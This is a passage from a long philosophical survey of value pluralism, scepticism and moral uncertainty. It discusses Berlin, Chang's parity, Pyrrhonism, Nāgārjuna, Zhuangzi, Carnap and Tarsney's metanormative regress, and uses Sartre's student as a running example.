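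Critics have accused Berlin of relativism. First Things' *The One and the Many* objects that if people must choose among several true moralities, "true" seems to mean only true for you or true for me. Berlin replied that a relativist treats moral disagreement like a preference for white coffee over black, which people who don't share it cannot understand. He thought people can understand the values of distant cultures because they share a human nature. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who takes milk can understand that others like their coffee black. Berlin also claimed that liberty is good for all human beings because of how they are constituted, even though only a minority have ever prized it. This is a better answer to the charge because a relativist has to deny it.

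In *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977), the philosopher Thomas Nagel tries to explain why values are plural. He distinguishes five types: obligations to particular people and institutions, general rights such as the right not to be assaulted, utility, the intrinsic worth of achievements such as scientific discoveries, and commitment to one's own projects. Utility matters from an impersonal standpoint that counts everyone, while obligations and projects matter from the standpoint of someone living a particular life. People can take up both standpoints, and Nagel does not think either reduces to the other. He therefore rejects any general system of priorities among values, whether or not it measures them on a common scale.

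This partly answers a common monist complaint that a bare list of values does not explain why the items are on it. Patricia Marino replies more directly that an explanation with fewer principles is better only if it is true, and it will not be true if there really are several values.

### Regret after a right choice

Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who gives up a belief after finding that it contradicts another has no reason to miss it, but a desire they act against in order to satisfy another may survive as regret. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Williams thinks a man in that position could be in agony afterwards without doubting that he had acted for the best.

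Michael Stocker uses such regret as an argument for pluralism. If two options differ only in how much of a single value they contain, the better one lacks nothing the worse one would have provided, so there is nothing to regret. Thomas Hurka replies with a choice between giving ten units of pleasure to one person and giving five to another. Even a hedonist who rightly chooses the ten can regret that the other person got nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not a moral loss, because for a hedonist it makes no moral difference whose pleasure it is.

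Hurka seems right that regret alone does not refute monism. Ross describes something harder for a monist to explain. A person who justifiably breaks a promise to relieve someone's distress will usually think she must make it up to the person she let down. A hedonist can recommend making amends when that would do good, but cannot say that she owes them to that person regardless of whether they would do good.

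### When neither option is better

If values are plural, two options may be impossible to rank. Philosophers usually defend this possibility with the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a choice between careers in law and philosophy.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
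3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. So they are not equally good.

The person choosing may not know which career is better. Chang answers this objection with cases that ignorance is unlikely to explain. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. She does not seem to lack any information she would need to compare them.

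Chang has another argument for cases like careers. Suppose we raise the lawyer's salary a dollar at a time, from a level at which law is clearly the worse career to one at which it is clearly better. A single dollar surely cannot turn the worse career into the better one, so at some salary law must be neither better nor worse. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one, contradicting the assumption. But this argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, and "better" may just be vague, as John Broome argues.

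Many philosophers conclude from the small-improvement argument that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no relation of relative value holds between them. Incomparability is a stronger claim than incommensurability, which means only that no common unit measures them. In a later paper, *Hard Choices*, Chang notes that a lifetime's achievement plainly contributes more to well-being than an apple pie does, even though no unit measures the two contributions.

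Chang thinks that many supposedly incomparable options are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Unlike equally good options, options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither. This can happen when options are very different in kind but close in overall value, as with two B-grade essays that have different strengths.

Chang argues that such options are comparable by considering Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each differing slightly from the last in one respect, connects Talentlessi with Michelangelo. If no small step can make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague, which makes the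 argument a version of the paradox of the heap. *How It All Relates* rejects both incomparability and parity, arguing that one of the three standard relations always holds, though vagueness may leave it indeterminate which.

This dispute matters less than it seems to someone who only wants to know what she may do. Joseph Raz, who believes that some options are incomparable, thinks that reasons make several options eligible and that a person can rationally choose any of them. Chang replies that choosing between truly incomparable options falls outside rational agency. But in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), she considers it roughly right that a person may rationally choose either of two options on a par. So Raz and Chang would both let the graduate become a lawyer or a philosopher.

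### Trading down

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose the graduate has an offer from a law firm that includes the extra $1,000. Someone offers to exchange it for the philosophy post, and she agrees, since she does not prefer the law job. She is then offered the law job without the extra $1,000 in exchange for the philosophy post, and she agrees again, since she does not prefer the philosophy post either, which leaves her $1,000 worse off than when she started.

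Unlike the woman who kept paying to swap apples, pears and oranges, the graduate never had to trade, because she did not prefer what she was offered to what she already had. Her defenders can say that her preferences permitted the loss but did not require it. This defence is weak because a rational person should not depend on luck to avoid an outcome she knows is worse.

A better reply is that she should never accept an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She could then take the philosophy post but would have to refuse the second exchange. Gustafsson, who denied that earlier plans have special authority, would object that only the options still open to her should matter. But the past often matters in ordinary life, most obviously when someone has made a promise. If she also committed herself to the philosophy post in taking it, in Chang's sense, she would have a further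 reason to refuse the second exchange.

She could also escape the trap by ranking every pair of options. But she would then have to name an exact salary at which law becomes better than philosophy, and she may have no good reason to choose one figure over another.

### Whether judgement is arbitrary

The most serious objection to pluralism is that, without a principle for ranking values, an agent can do whatever she likes and call it judgement. Ross first answers that his rivals have the same problem. Someone who thinks knowledge and pleasure are both good, and that we should produce as much good as possible, still has to judge which of two goods is greater. This is a fair reply to a consequentialist with several values, but a weaker one to a hedonist, who at least in theory has only one thing to measure.

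Nagel appeals to Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. He thinks that when justification has gone as far as it can, a person may proceed "without further justification, but without irrationality either". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this faculty can look like magical vision. A pluralist cannot say that the wise person sees which option contains more goodness, because that would make goodness the single value.

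Stocker helps explain how we compare different values. We may not know how to compare the pleasure of lying on a beach directly with the understanding we would gain from discussing philosophy, but we can ask which would make for a better-spent day. This still leaves open what makes a day well spent. Even without a formula, other people can criticise a judgement by pointing out something the agent overlooked, or by asking whether she would say the same if her own interests were on the other side. Such checks expose bad judgement, but they do not show that good judges will always agree.

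Jonathan Dancy goes further than Ross and defends particularism, which uses no general principles. Ross thought that some features, such as keeping a promise, always count in an act's favour. Dancy argues that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it, but if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you.

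On this view, an agent has no principle for ranking values because the importance of each consideration depends on the rest of the situation. Good judgement means seeing how the details fit together. A follower of Ross can reply that the real principle is to return things to their rightful owners. Dancy would expect further exceptions, and neither side can settle this by listing cases. Brad Hooker raises the practical worry that it would be hard to trust a particularist to keep her word when she does not think a promise always counts for something. Dancy's theory explains why a formula for ranking values might be impossible, but Ross's list is more help to an inexperienced person, since she at least learns from it what to look for.

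### Several adequate moralities

The pluralists discussed so far disagree about how to act on values that are the same for everyone. David Wong argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that there is also more than one true morality, though many moralities are false. He calls this view pluralistic relativism.

Wong thinks people developed moralities to make cooperation possible and to bring order to their own conflicting motives. These functions, together with human nature, limit what an adequate morality can be. It must include some norm of reciprocity, because few people will go on helping those who never help them in return. People must also be able to justify it to those who live under it without telling them falsehoods, which rules out a caste system that depends on myths about inferior birth. But a morality centred on community and family and one centred on individual rights might both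 meet these conditions.

Part of Wong's evidence is what he calls moral ambivalence. We sometimes see how a reasonable person could rank the same values differently, and then become less sure that ours is the only correct ranking. Berlin could accept this and still say that the values are the same for everyone. For Wong, whether a son ought to put his parents before his career may depend on which adequate morality he lives under.

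The limits may be too loose. A society could cooperate smoothly while treating animals or foreigners with great cruelty, and Wong's tests might not rule it out. A critic can also ask why a morality's function should determine whether it is true. Wong's best answer, though it will not persuade a realist, is that he does not believe in any moral facts independent of human needs, so there is no other standard for judging moralities.

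### Why philosophers go on disagreeing

Nicholas Rescher proposed a pluralism about philosophy itself in *The Strife of Systems* (1985). He thinks philosophical problems typically arise from a set of claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. Carlsmith's three claims about the expensive suit, the drowning child and the distant child are an example. Logic requires us to give up at least one of the three but doesn't determine which one.

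Rescher argues that people decide by appealing to cognitive values, such as simplicity, generality and fit with common experience. They weigh these values differently, partly because their life experiences differ, so equally competent philosophers keep reaching different conclusions. Similarly, in the model of Beisbart and colleagues, the weights on systematicity and faithfulness determined whether the agent gave up her judgement about the trolley.

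Rescher denies that this makes every philosophical position as good as any other. Someone with definite cognitive values may find only one answer reasonable by those values, and she has no other standpoint from which to choose. But if she acquired them as accidentally as Cohen acquired his view of analytic truths at Oxford, she may still wonder whether she can trust them. Rescher's account fits the dispute about pluralism well, since monists tend to value simplicity and pluralists fidelity to moral experience. It is not the only possible explanation, though, because people also keep disagreeing about questions that are merely very difficult.

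### The student's choice for a pluralist

A pluralist would first ask the student what he owes and to whom. Ross thought the duty to obey the law arises from gratitude to one's country, an implicit promise and the good that laws do. The student could likewise analyse his patriotism as a debt of gratitude to France and a duty of beneficence to the people under occupation. He owes his mother gratitude too, and if he has let her rely on him, he may have made her an implicit promise. Leaving would hurt her, and fighting would probably mean killing. His wish for revenge does not match any duty on Ross's list, except perhaps as a confused sense of justice.

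He would then have to judge which duties were most pressing, given his chances of reaching a fighting unit. Ross's view that not harming people usually comes before helping them gives him some reason to stay. Berlin would advise him to look for a compromise and avoid the worst suffering. Whichever duty he chose, he would still owe something under the other. If he left, he ought to write to his mother and support her as best he could.

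If slightly better odds of reaching England would not settle the matter, he might conclude that neither option is better and that he may choose either. But he could not be sure, because the feeling that neither is better is much the same whether the options are on a par, incomparable or just hard to compare. One more conversation with his mother might show him that he had stopped thinking too soon. Wong's relativism would not settle the matter either, because he has grown up with both the morality of family devotion and that of citizenship.

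## Giving up the search for a correct framework

Value pluralists reject the idea of a single basic value, but they still think there is a correct account of which values there are. Some thinkers go further and think the search for one is a mistake. On this view, Sartre's student has to make a decision, but he is not missing a theory that would settle it. Versions of the idea arose in ancient Greece, India and China, and again in twentieth-century philosophy of language.

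### Suspending judgement

The Greek sceptics called Pyrrhonists were named after Pyrrho, who lived around 300 BC. Sextus Empiricus described their method roughly five centuries later in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which calls scepticism an ability, not a doctrine. The sceptic answers each argument with another that seems equally convincing, finds that he can neither affirm nor deny the conclusion, and suspends judgement. If someone argues from the order of the heavens that a god looks after the world, the sceptic replies that good people often suffer while bad people prosper.

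When the sceptic cannot answer an argument, he points out that a school's theory was just as sound before its founder was born, though nobody could see its merits then. Likewise, he says, an equally good opposing argument may exist that nobody has found yet.

Later sceptics collected five general arguments for challenging a claim, the Five Modes. Suppose a Kantian claims that lying is always wrong. The sceptic can reply that people disagree about this, or that how lying seems depends on who is judging. If she gives a reason, he can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on without end. If she stops at a principle she merely assumes, he can assume the opposite. If she supports the principle with judgements that depend on it, she is arguing in a circle. Nelson Goodman accepted such circles and called them virtuous, but Sextus would have suspended judgement.

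According to Sextus, the sceptics had hoped to gain peace of mind by finding out which opinions were true. They failed, suspended judgement, and found that peace of mind followed anyway. He compares them to the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge at the picture, and accidentally produced the effect he wanted. Sextus explains that people who believe some things are good by nature chase them anxiously and then dread losing them. A sceptic still feels cold and thirst, but he avoids the added distress of believing that these sensations are evil by nature.

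Sextus's only evidence for this is the sceptics' own experience, which may not apply to the student, who is troubled largely because he doesn't know what he owes his mother. Some sceptics also treated the claim that every argument has an equally strong counterargument as an instruction to find one, so that a persuasive philosopher wouldn't disturb their tranquillity. Anyone who follows that instruction has stopped weighing arguments impartially, so if the two sides then seem equally strong to them, that is weaker evidence that they are.

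Few people are as evenly balanced between rival claims as Sextus requires. He holds that anyone who finds one such claim more probable than its rival is not a sceptic. A student with a credence of 0.6 in the morality of devotion would not qualify as a sceptic, and would have more reason to weigh the two moralities than to suspend judgement.

Sextus describes the sceptics as still searching for the truth, unlike philosophers who think they have found it and those who think nobody can. The sceptics have given up only the belief that they need an answer before they can live calmly.

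### Letting go of views

Some poems in the Aṭṭhakavagga, a very old Buddhist collection, warn against attachment to views. In one of them, the Cūḷaviyūha Sutta, rival teachers each call their opponents fools for rejecting their doctrine. The Buddha replies that if rejecting someone else's doctrine made a person a fool, all of them would be fools. In another, he tells a man called Māgandiya that people do not become pure either by holding views or by having none. Scholars disagree about whether the poems recommend having no views at all or holding correct ones without attachment.

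In the Alagaddūpama Sutta (MN 22), the Buddha describes a man who builds a raft of branches and leaves to escape from a dangerous shore. Once he has crossed, he would be foolish to carry the raft on his head just because it had been useful. The Buddha says his teaching is also for crossing over, not for holding on to. But he tells this story while correcting a monk who has badly misunderstood the teaching, so he cannot mean that any view is as good as another. The man also needs the raft until he reaches the other side.

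Nāgārjuna, the founder of the Madhyamaka school, gave philosophical arguments for letting go of views. He held that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has a nature independent of everything else. A table, for instance, depends on its parts, its causes and the human practice of treating such things as tables. Emptiness itself is empty in the same way. Garfield (1994) explains in *Dependent Arising and the Emptiness of Emptiness* that emptiness is an aspect of the ordinary world, not a deeper reality hidden behind it.

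Nāgārjuna writes that "emptiness is the relinquishing of all views" and that people who make a view out of emptiness have accomplished nothing. His commentator Candrakīrti compares such people to someone who is told "I have nothing" and asks for the nothing. Candrakīrti also quotes a scripture in which the Buddha compares emptiness to a medicine that cures a patient but will make him ill again if it stays in his stomach.

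*Emptiness and Positionlessness* (2016) describes a long Tibetan dispute about which views Nāgārjuna wanted people to give up. Tsongkhapa, the founder of the Geluk school, argued that people should give up only false views, which hold that things have natures of their own. He thought that otherwise there would be no correct view to lead anyone to nirvana, and studying Nāgārjuna would be pointless. *Emptiness and Positionlessness* defends an older interpretation, associated with the translator Ngog Loden Sherab, that Nāgārjuna meant every view. It argues that to have a view is to regard some thing as having a certain nature, but emptiness is neither a thing nor a nature, so someone who perceives it directly has no view of it.

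On either interpretation, Nāgārjuna still accepts ordinary claims. He distinguishes conventional truth, which is truth by ordinary human standards, from the ultimate truth that nothing has a nature of its own. He holds that nobody can teach the ultimate truth without relying on conventional truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory of Two Truths in India* adds that knowing conventional truth grounds people's everyday practice of forming beliefs.

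This limits how much Madhyamaka can do to resolve disagreements between ethical frameworks. If the student stopped thinking of duty as part of the ultimate nature of things, he might hold his opinions less rigidly. But a Kantian and a consequentialist could both restate their theories as claims about conventional truth and still disagree as much as before. Buddhists traditionally attribute the *Ratnāvalī*, a book of moral and political advice for a king, to Nāgārjuna. If he wrote it, he cannot have thought that emptiness made such advice unnecessary.

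### Disputes without a neutral judge

The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi lived in the fourth century BC, when Confucians and Mohists were arguing about how people should live. The Mohists followed Mozi, who judged practices by whether they benefited everyone and wanted people to care about other families as much as their own. Confucians thought a son owed more to his own parents. The student's two moralities differ in a similar way.

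In the second chapter of the *Zhuangzi* (trans. Eno, 2010), Zhuangzi observes that each school affirms what the other denies. He then imagines two people looking for someone to settle their argument. A judge who agrees with one of them cannot settle it, because the other has no reason to accept the verdict. A judge who disagrees with both only adds a third opinion, and one who agrees with both leaves the argument unresolved.

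Zhuangzi's argument is more convincing for the dispute between Confucians and Mohists, who disagree about what counts as a good reason, than for a dispute about arithmetic. When two pupils disagree about a sum, a teacher who agrees with one of them can settle the matter because all three accept the same rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi* interprets the chapter as rejecting any appeal to nature as a judge. Nature makes many ways of life possible, but only living creatures judge some right and others wrong. The sage can therefore work with other people's judgements without insisting on his own, which Zhuangzi calls "walking a double path". He illustrates this with a keeper who offers his monkeys three nuts in the morning and four in the evening. The monkeys are furious, so he offers four in the morning and three in the evening, and they are delighted.

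The monkeys get seven nuts either way, but how well off the student's mother is depends on whether he stays or leaves. The monkey story therefore fits frameworks that recommend the same act for different reasons, but not frameworks that recommend different acts.

Zhuangzi admires skill more than theory. One of his characters, Cook Ding, has cut up so many oxen that he no longer needs to look, and his knife follows the openings in the carcass. Someone with similar skill in dealing with people might be very good at comforting a grieving mother. But the student, unlike the cook, is still trying to find out what his job is.

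### Carnap's two kinds of question

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that some old philosophical disputes, such as whether numbers or physical objects really exist, rest on badly framed questions. To talk about a new kind of thing, people need rules for using the new words, and Carnap calls a system of such rules a linguistic framework.

Internal questions arise within a linguistic framework, whose rules determine how to answer them. Someone who accepts the rules of arithmetic can work out whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and someone who accepts ordinary talk about objects can look to see whether there is a piece of paper on the desk. An external question concerns the whole system, such as whether numbers are real. Carnap thinks this question has no theoretical answer, because being real, in the scientific sense,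 just means having a place within the system. He thinks people can sensibly ask only whether to adopt a way of talking, and that they should consider how efficient, fruitful and simple it is for their purposes.

One can extend Carnap's distinction to ethics, although he was not writing about it. Whether utilitarianism requires someone to break a certain promise would be an internal question, and whether utilitarianism is correct would be an external one. People would then have to decide whether to adopt utilitarian ways of thinking, much as Hare thought they must make a decision of principle.

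The extension has a serious weakness. A physicist can choose the language that makes prediction easiest because she already wants to predict. But an ethical framework is partly about which purposes to have. The student cannot choose between his two moralities by asking which better serves his purposes, since he is trying to decide what those should be.

Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, objected to Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions. The teaching notes *Critique of Carnap* (2023) explain that he took external questions to be about a whole category of things, such as numbers, and internal ones to be about part of a category, such as prime numbers. But what counts as a whole category depends on how we set up the language. Logicians use variables, such as *x*, to stand for any member of a category. If we use one kind of variable for everything, numbers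 become part of a larger category, and "Are there numbers?" becomes an internal question.

Quine also rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which had divided Cohen's contemporaries at Oxford and Harvard. He thought people revise both kinds for similar reasons, to make the whole system simpler or fit experience better. If he was right, choosing a framework is partly a theoretical question after all. Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that Quine's criticisms don't undermine Carnap's main points, whereas Ebbs (2019), in *Carnap on Analyticity and Existence*, defends Quine's interpretation of Carnap. In ethics, Quine's approach would lead back to something like wide reflective equilibrium, in which any principle can be revised.

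### Wittgenstein's therapy

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many philosophical problems come from misunderstanding our own language. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he compares his methods for removing such problems to therapies. He asks the reader to look for something that all games have in common, and says the reader will find only overlapping similarities, like those between family members. He suggests that anyone puzzled by the word "good" should ask how they learned it and expect it to have a family of meanings too. Philosophers who assume that all right acts share one feature may be making the same mistake as someone who looks for the essence of games.

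Wittgenstein discussed a case very like the student's with his friend Rush Rhees in the 1940s. A man has concluded that he must either leave his wife or give up his research on cancer. If he accepts Christian ethics, he may be certain that he has to stay with her. Someone with Nietzsche's ethics might tell him the opposite. Rhees reports that Wittgenstein saw no sense in asking which ethics was right, because nobody knows what would count as settling the question. He compared it to asking which of two standards of accuracy is right.

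That comparison is only partly convincing. A carpenter and a watchmaker can use different standards of accuracy without conflict because they do different jobs. The researcher has one marriage, and he cannot follow both ethics when they conflict about it. Wittgenstein may be right that no further fact would settle the matter, but the researcher still has to decide what to do.

### Whether good conduct needs stable views

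Some people who practise Buddhism today apply the idea of letting go to every worldview, including scientific ones. They argue that no set of beliefs can give the right answer in every situation, and that more thought or computing power would not change this. They therefore try to give up each fixed view in turn, including their picture of themselves, and believe they make fewer mistakes as a result.

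Even if every worldview sometimes fails, it does not follow that people should give them all up, because a flawed worldview can still be much better than another, or than none.

Critics also object that ethical conduct requires stable principles. If a person's views shift easily, she cannot commit herself in advance, and more forceful people may sway her. Defenders of letting go agree that changing one's mind out of fear or convenience is bad, but they point out that even firm principles can collapse under extreme pressure. They compare principles to tennis drills. The correct stroke feels awkward at first, but with enough practice it feels more natural than the player's old one, and she no longer has to think about it. The critics reply that people who are confused about what to do still need to argue about principles. They also suspect that someone who relies on explicit principles is more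 likely to become a good person than someone who is kind by instinct and sees no point in such arguments.

Someone who has let go of her principles needs a way to check whether she is acting better or merely feels less conflict, just as a tennis player can check a shot by seeing where the ball lands. If she follows the Kālāma Sutta and consults the wise, she still needs some view about who is wise.

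### Whether giving up the search refutes itself

The advice to give up all views looks like a view itself, so people should give it up too. Sextus accepts this about the sceptics' formulas, such as "no more this than that", and compares them to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they flush out. He also denies that he is asserting anything about how things really are, and says that "I determine nothing" only reports his state of mind. Wittgenstein used a similar image near the end of his early *Tractatus*, writing that readers who understand him will recognise his propositions as nonsensical and must discard them like a ladder they have climbed.

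Nāgārjuna's opponents argued that if everything is empty, his own words are empty too and cannot refute anyone. He replied that he has no proposition to defend, and that a cart is also empty but can still carry wood. According to *Emptiness and Positionlessness*, his opponents assumed that a sentence has meaning only if it expresses a proposition that exists independently of language. Nāgārjuna denies that there are such propositions, but he still uses words and regards what he says as true by ordinary standards.

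Zhuangzi himself admits that he is affirming something when he describes a sage who has stopped affirming and denying. Later he wonders whether he has said anything at all.

These replies avoid contradiction, but they also weaken the case for giving up the search. If Sextus is only reporting how the arguments strike him, a Kantian has no reason to suspend judgement unless they strike her the same way. Carnap, by contrast, asserts that external questions have no theoretical answers, so he has to defend that claim against Quine. Anyone who wants to persuade others that the search is a mistake needs at least one view about why it is.

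### Acting without a framework

Ancient critics objected that a person with no beliefs could not act. Sextus Empiricus answered that sceptics live by appearances. They accept that honey tastes sweet to them but suspend judgement about whether it is sweet by nature. They rely on their natural ability to perceive and think, feelings such as hunger, the laws and customs of their community, and the practical skills they have learned.

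The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* notes that Pyrrhonists have no beliefs about philosophical or scientific questions, and that some interpreters think they have no beliefs at all. Michael Frede argued that they could keep ordinary beliefs, in which case they could clearly act. Myles Burnyeat thought that Sextus's arguments removed ordinary beliefs too, and doubted that anyone could live without any beliefs.

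Even if a sceptic can act, he may just do whatever is customary. In *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus says that when a tyrant orders a sceptic to do something unspeakable, the sceptic may refuse or comply, depending on the laws and customs he grew up with. A sceptic from a decent community might therefore resist, but he would have no grounds for thinking that he had acted better than a sceptic from a cruel community who obeyed.

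The student lives under a real tyranny, and appearances do not settle his choice. He feels for both his mother and his dead brother. By French custom, he should look after his mother and defend his country. Joining the Free French was a crime under French law at the time, so a sceptic who followed the law would stay at home. He could do whatever felt most pressing when the time came, and he might be calmer if he did not believe either choice was right by nature. But he went to Sartre for advice because his feelings and customs conflicted.

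He can do more with conventional truth, because it includes ordinary ways of correcting errors. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake can look again, and the student can find out more about his mother's needs or the route through Spain. He can also criticise a custom by showing that it rests on a falsehood or causes suffering. The Madhyamaka scholar Tom Tillemans has asked how far such criticism can go if conventional truth is whatever people already accept. If it cannot go far, followers of Madhyamaka are as likely to conform to custom as Sextus's sceptics. If it can, the student will have to argue about whether his mother's suffering matters more than his country's freedom, and the rival frameworks will again give different answers.

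He may still find it a relief to stop looking for a proof. He could then make up his mind without feeling that he had missed an answer a better philosopher would have found. But he could feel the same relief whether he stayed or left.

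## Whether frameworks can be judged without relying on one

Anyone who compares ethical frameworks needs a standard, and that standard may already favour one of them. We concede a good deal to consequentialists if we judge a framework by what happens when people follow it, and something to Kantians if we ask whether everyone could accept it. A neutral standard would be one that people on every side could accept without first giving up their own view.

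### The problem of the criterion

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the general difficulty in his 1973 lecture "The Problem of the Criterion". We can ask which of our beliefs amount to knowledge, and how to tell knowledge from opinion. To answer the first question, we seem to need a method for sorting good beliefs from bad ones. But to check that the method works, we seem to need examples of good beliefs already.

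Chisholm saw three possible responses to the questions of what we know and how we can tell whether we know it. One can start from cases, such as the belief that one has hands, and accept only methods that agree with them. One can start from a method, such as trusting only the senses, and reject every belief that fails it. Or one can be a sceptic and conclude that nobody can answer either question. Chisholm started from cases but admitted that he could not defend this choice without begging the question.

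Moral philosophers divide in the same way. Ross started from a case: he rejected utilitarianism because it implied that one should break a promise for a very slight gain. Utilitarians who accept that the doctor should kill one patient to save five start from a method. Sextus Empiricus was a sceptic. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, notes that moral theory has no well-established foundations. Korsgaard starts from conceptual truths about agency, Sidgwick from axioms he considers self-evident and Rawls from considered judgements. Others start from the bargains that idealised people would strike or from the evolutionary function of moral norms. Given their starting points, it is unsurprising that Korsgaard arrives at a Kantian theory and Sidgwick at a utilitarian one.

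Anyone asked to justify a framework's starting point faces the Pyrrhonists' choice between an endless regress of reasons, a circular argument and an unsupported assumption.

### A regress of rules

Metanormative rules are meant to help people who cannot decide between ethical theories. But Sartre's student may also be unsure whether to average across his two moralities or follow the one he finds more credible. He would then need a rule for choosing between those rules, and he could be unsure about that one too. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* counts this among the three most serious worries about the approach.

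Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns the worry into an argument.

1. An agent may choose an option only if some true rule permits it and applies to her.
2. Suppose that rules apply only to people who accept them. If she has some credence in a rival rule that forbids the option, she needs a higher rule that takes this doubt into account.
3. A reasonable person has some doubt of this kind at every level.
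4. So, on that supposition, she may never do anything.
5. This is absurd, so at least one rule applies to people whether or not they accept it.

The argument concerns an ideal agent who can reason for as long as she likes with no downside. Real people could stop when the downsides of more thought would be too great. Tarsney thinks the conclusion also holds for them, because they are trying to approximate the ideal agent's choice.

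He also has a simpler argument that doesn't involve a regress. Suppose that a requirement of rationality binds me only if I think it at least 50% likely that it does. If I think it 47% likely that I must choose a particular option, I could then infer that I am certainly free to refuse it. That is plainly bad reasoning, so I can be wrong about what rationality requires of me.

Sepielli suggests that people can act on a rule they are not certain of, as long as they are not thinking about their doubt. He would not bet his life on his beliefs about guitar strings, but he plays a guitar chord without hesitating, whereas on a banjo he has to try to play one. He concedes that this explains how people can act, but not whether they are being reckless. It also offers little help to the student, who is painfully aware of his doubts.

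### When the levels converge

Philip Trammell found conditions under which the regress does no harm because the rules' verdicts get closer together at each level. Suppose the student has a credence of 0.5 in each morality, and leaving for England is worth 12 on the wider morality and 0 on the morality of devotion. He is evenly divided between two rules. One values an option at its average, and the other, more cautious rule values it halfway between its average and its worst value.

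Leaving scores 6 under the averaging rule and 3 under the cautious rule. Since he doesn't know which score to trust, he applies both rules to the 6 and the 3, and then to the results.

| Step | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 4.03 | 3.98 |

Both columns approach 4. If staying is worth 3.5 on both moralities, the rules disagree at the first step, but both favour leaving from the second step onwards. If staying is worth exactly 4, they disagree at every step. He can still work out that the two options are equally good, but only by finding the value the series approaches.

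The result requires the agent to have credence in only a finite number of rules at each level, and each rule to give every option a value on a shared numerical scale. Each rule must also compromise, meaning it must put an option's value strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below, unless those are the same. An ordinary series of steps is guaranteed to be enough only if, in addition, small changes in the values a rule starts from produce only small changes in its results, and the agent treats doubts at every level in the same way. Without these last two conditions, the levels may have to continue beyond all the finite ones.

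Tarsney considers the result important but objects that many familiar rules don't meet its conditions. My Favourite Theory does not compromise, because it takes its verdict from a single theory, and some rules only rank options. One uncompromising rule can also decide the outcome, even when the student has little confidence in it. Suppose he is 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident, at every level, in a rule that values each option at its worst. The averaging rule's value for leaving starts at 6 and falls by 1% at each step, so it eventually drops below any positive number. He should then prefer any option that is certain to do the slightest good over leaving. He could avoid this by ruling out such rules at the start, but he would need a reason to be certain they are wrong.

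### Stopping at one rule

Tarsney's own solution is that a single rule, the enkratic principle, binds everyone, including people who doubt it. It requires people to act on their beliefs about what they have most reason to do. He suggests that people who are unsure what that is should maximise expected choiceworthiness.

He stops there because he thinks practical rationality means responding appropriately to what one believes counts for or against an option. The belief that an act would break a promise is about such a consideration, but the belief that averaging is the correct rule is not. The student's choice should therefore reflect his doubts about devotion and country but not his doubts about averaging.

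This ends the regress, but it starts from a method, as Chisholm said people might. Tarsney uses averaging mainly as an example and leans towards a different version of the principle. That version forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one. A student who cannot tell which version is correct may follow the wrong one and, on Tarsney's view, be irrational without knowing it. That seems acceptable, since any general account of rationality will apply to some people who reject it.

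### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

If a rule can bind people who doubt it, a critic can ask why that rule should not be an ordinary moral one. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden argue that ordinary moral rules do bind people who doubt them. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral theory and on their beliefs about ordinary facts, and that moral uncertainty generally makes no difference.

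*The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) describes Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob is 90% sure that he should, but after listening to a conservative speaker, he thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, averaging the two views, weighted by his confidence in each, implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

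Harman's main argument is about blame. A woman who gives her dying husband poison, with every reason to think it is the cure, is not to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs worked the same way, a person who held a terrible moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman denies that false moral views excuse anyone. Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* summarises a further argument by Weatherson that people should care about happiness and suffering themselves, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetishism.

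The usual reply is that people need guidance they can use, and the advice to follow the true theory doesn't help a student who is trying to find out which theory is true. Sepielli (2017) answers Harman by replacing the agent's actual credences with the probabilities her evidence supports, and argues that this shows what would count as her best try at doing what she has reason to do. Bob's evidence presumably gives the conservative view almost no support, so he should teach Sue. This is a good answer about Bob, but people who disagree about ethics often also disagree about what supports a moral claim.

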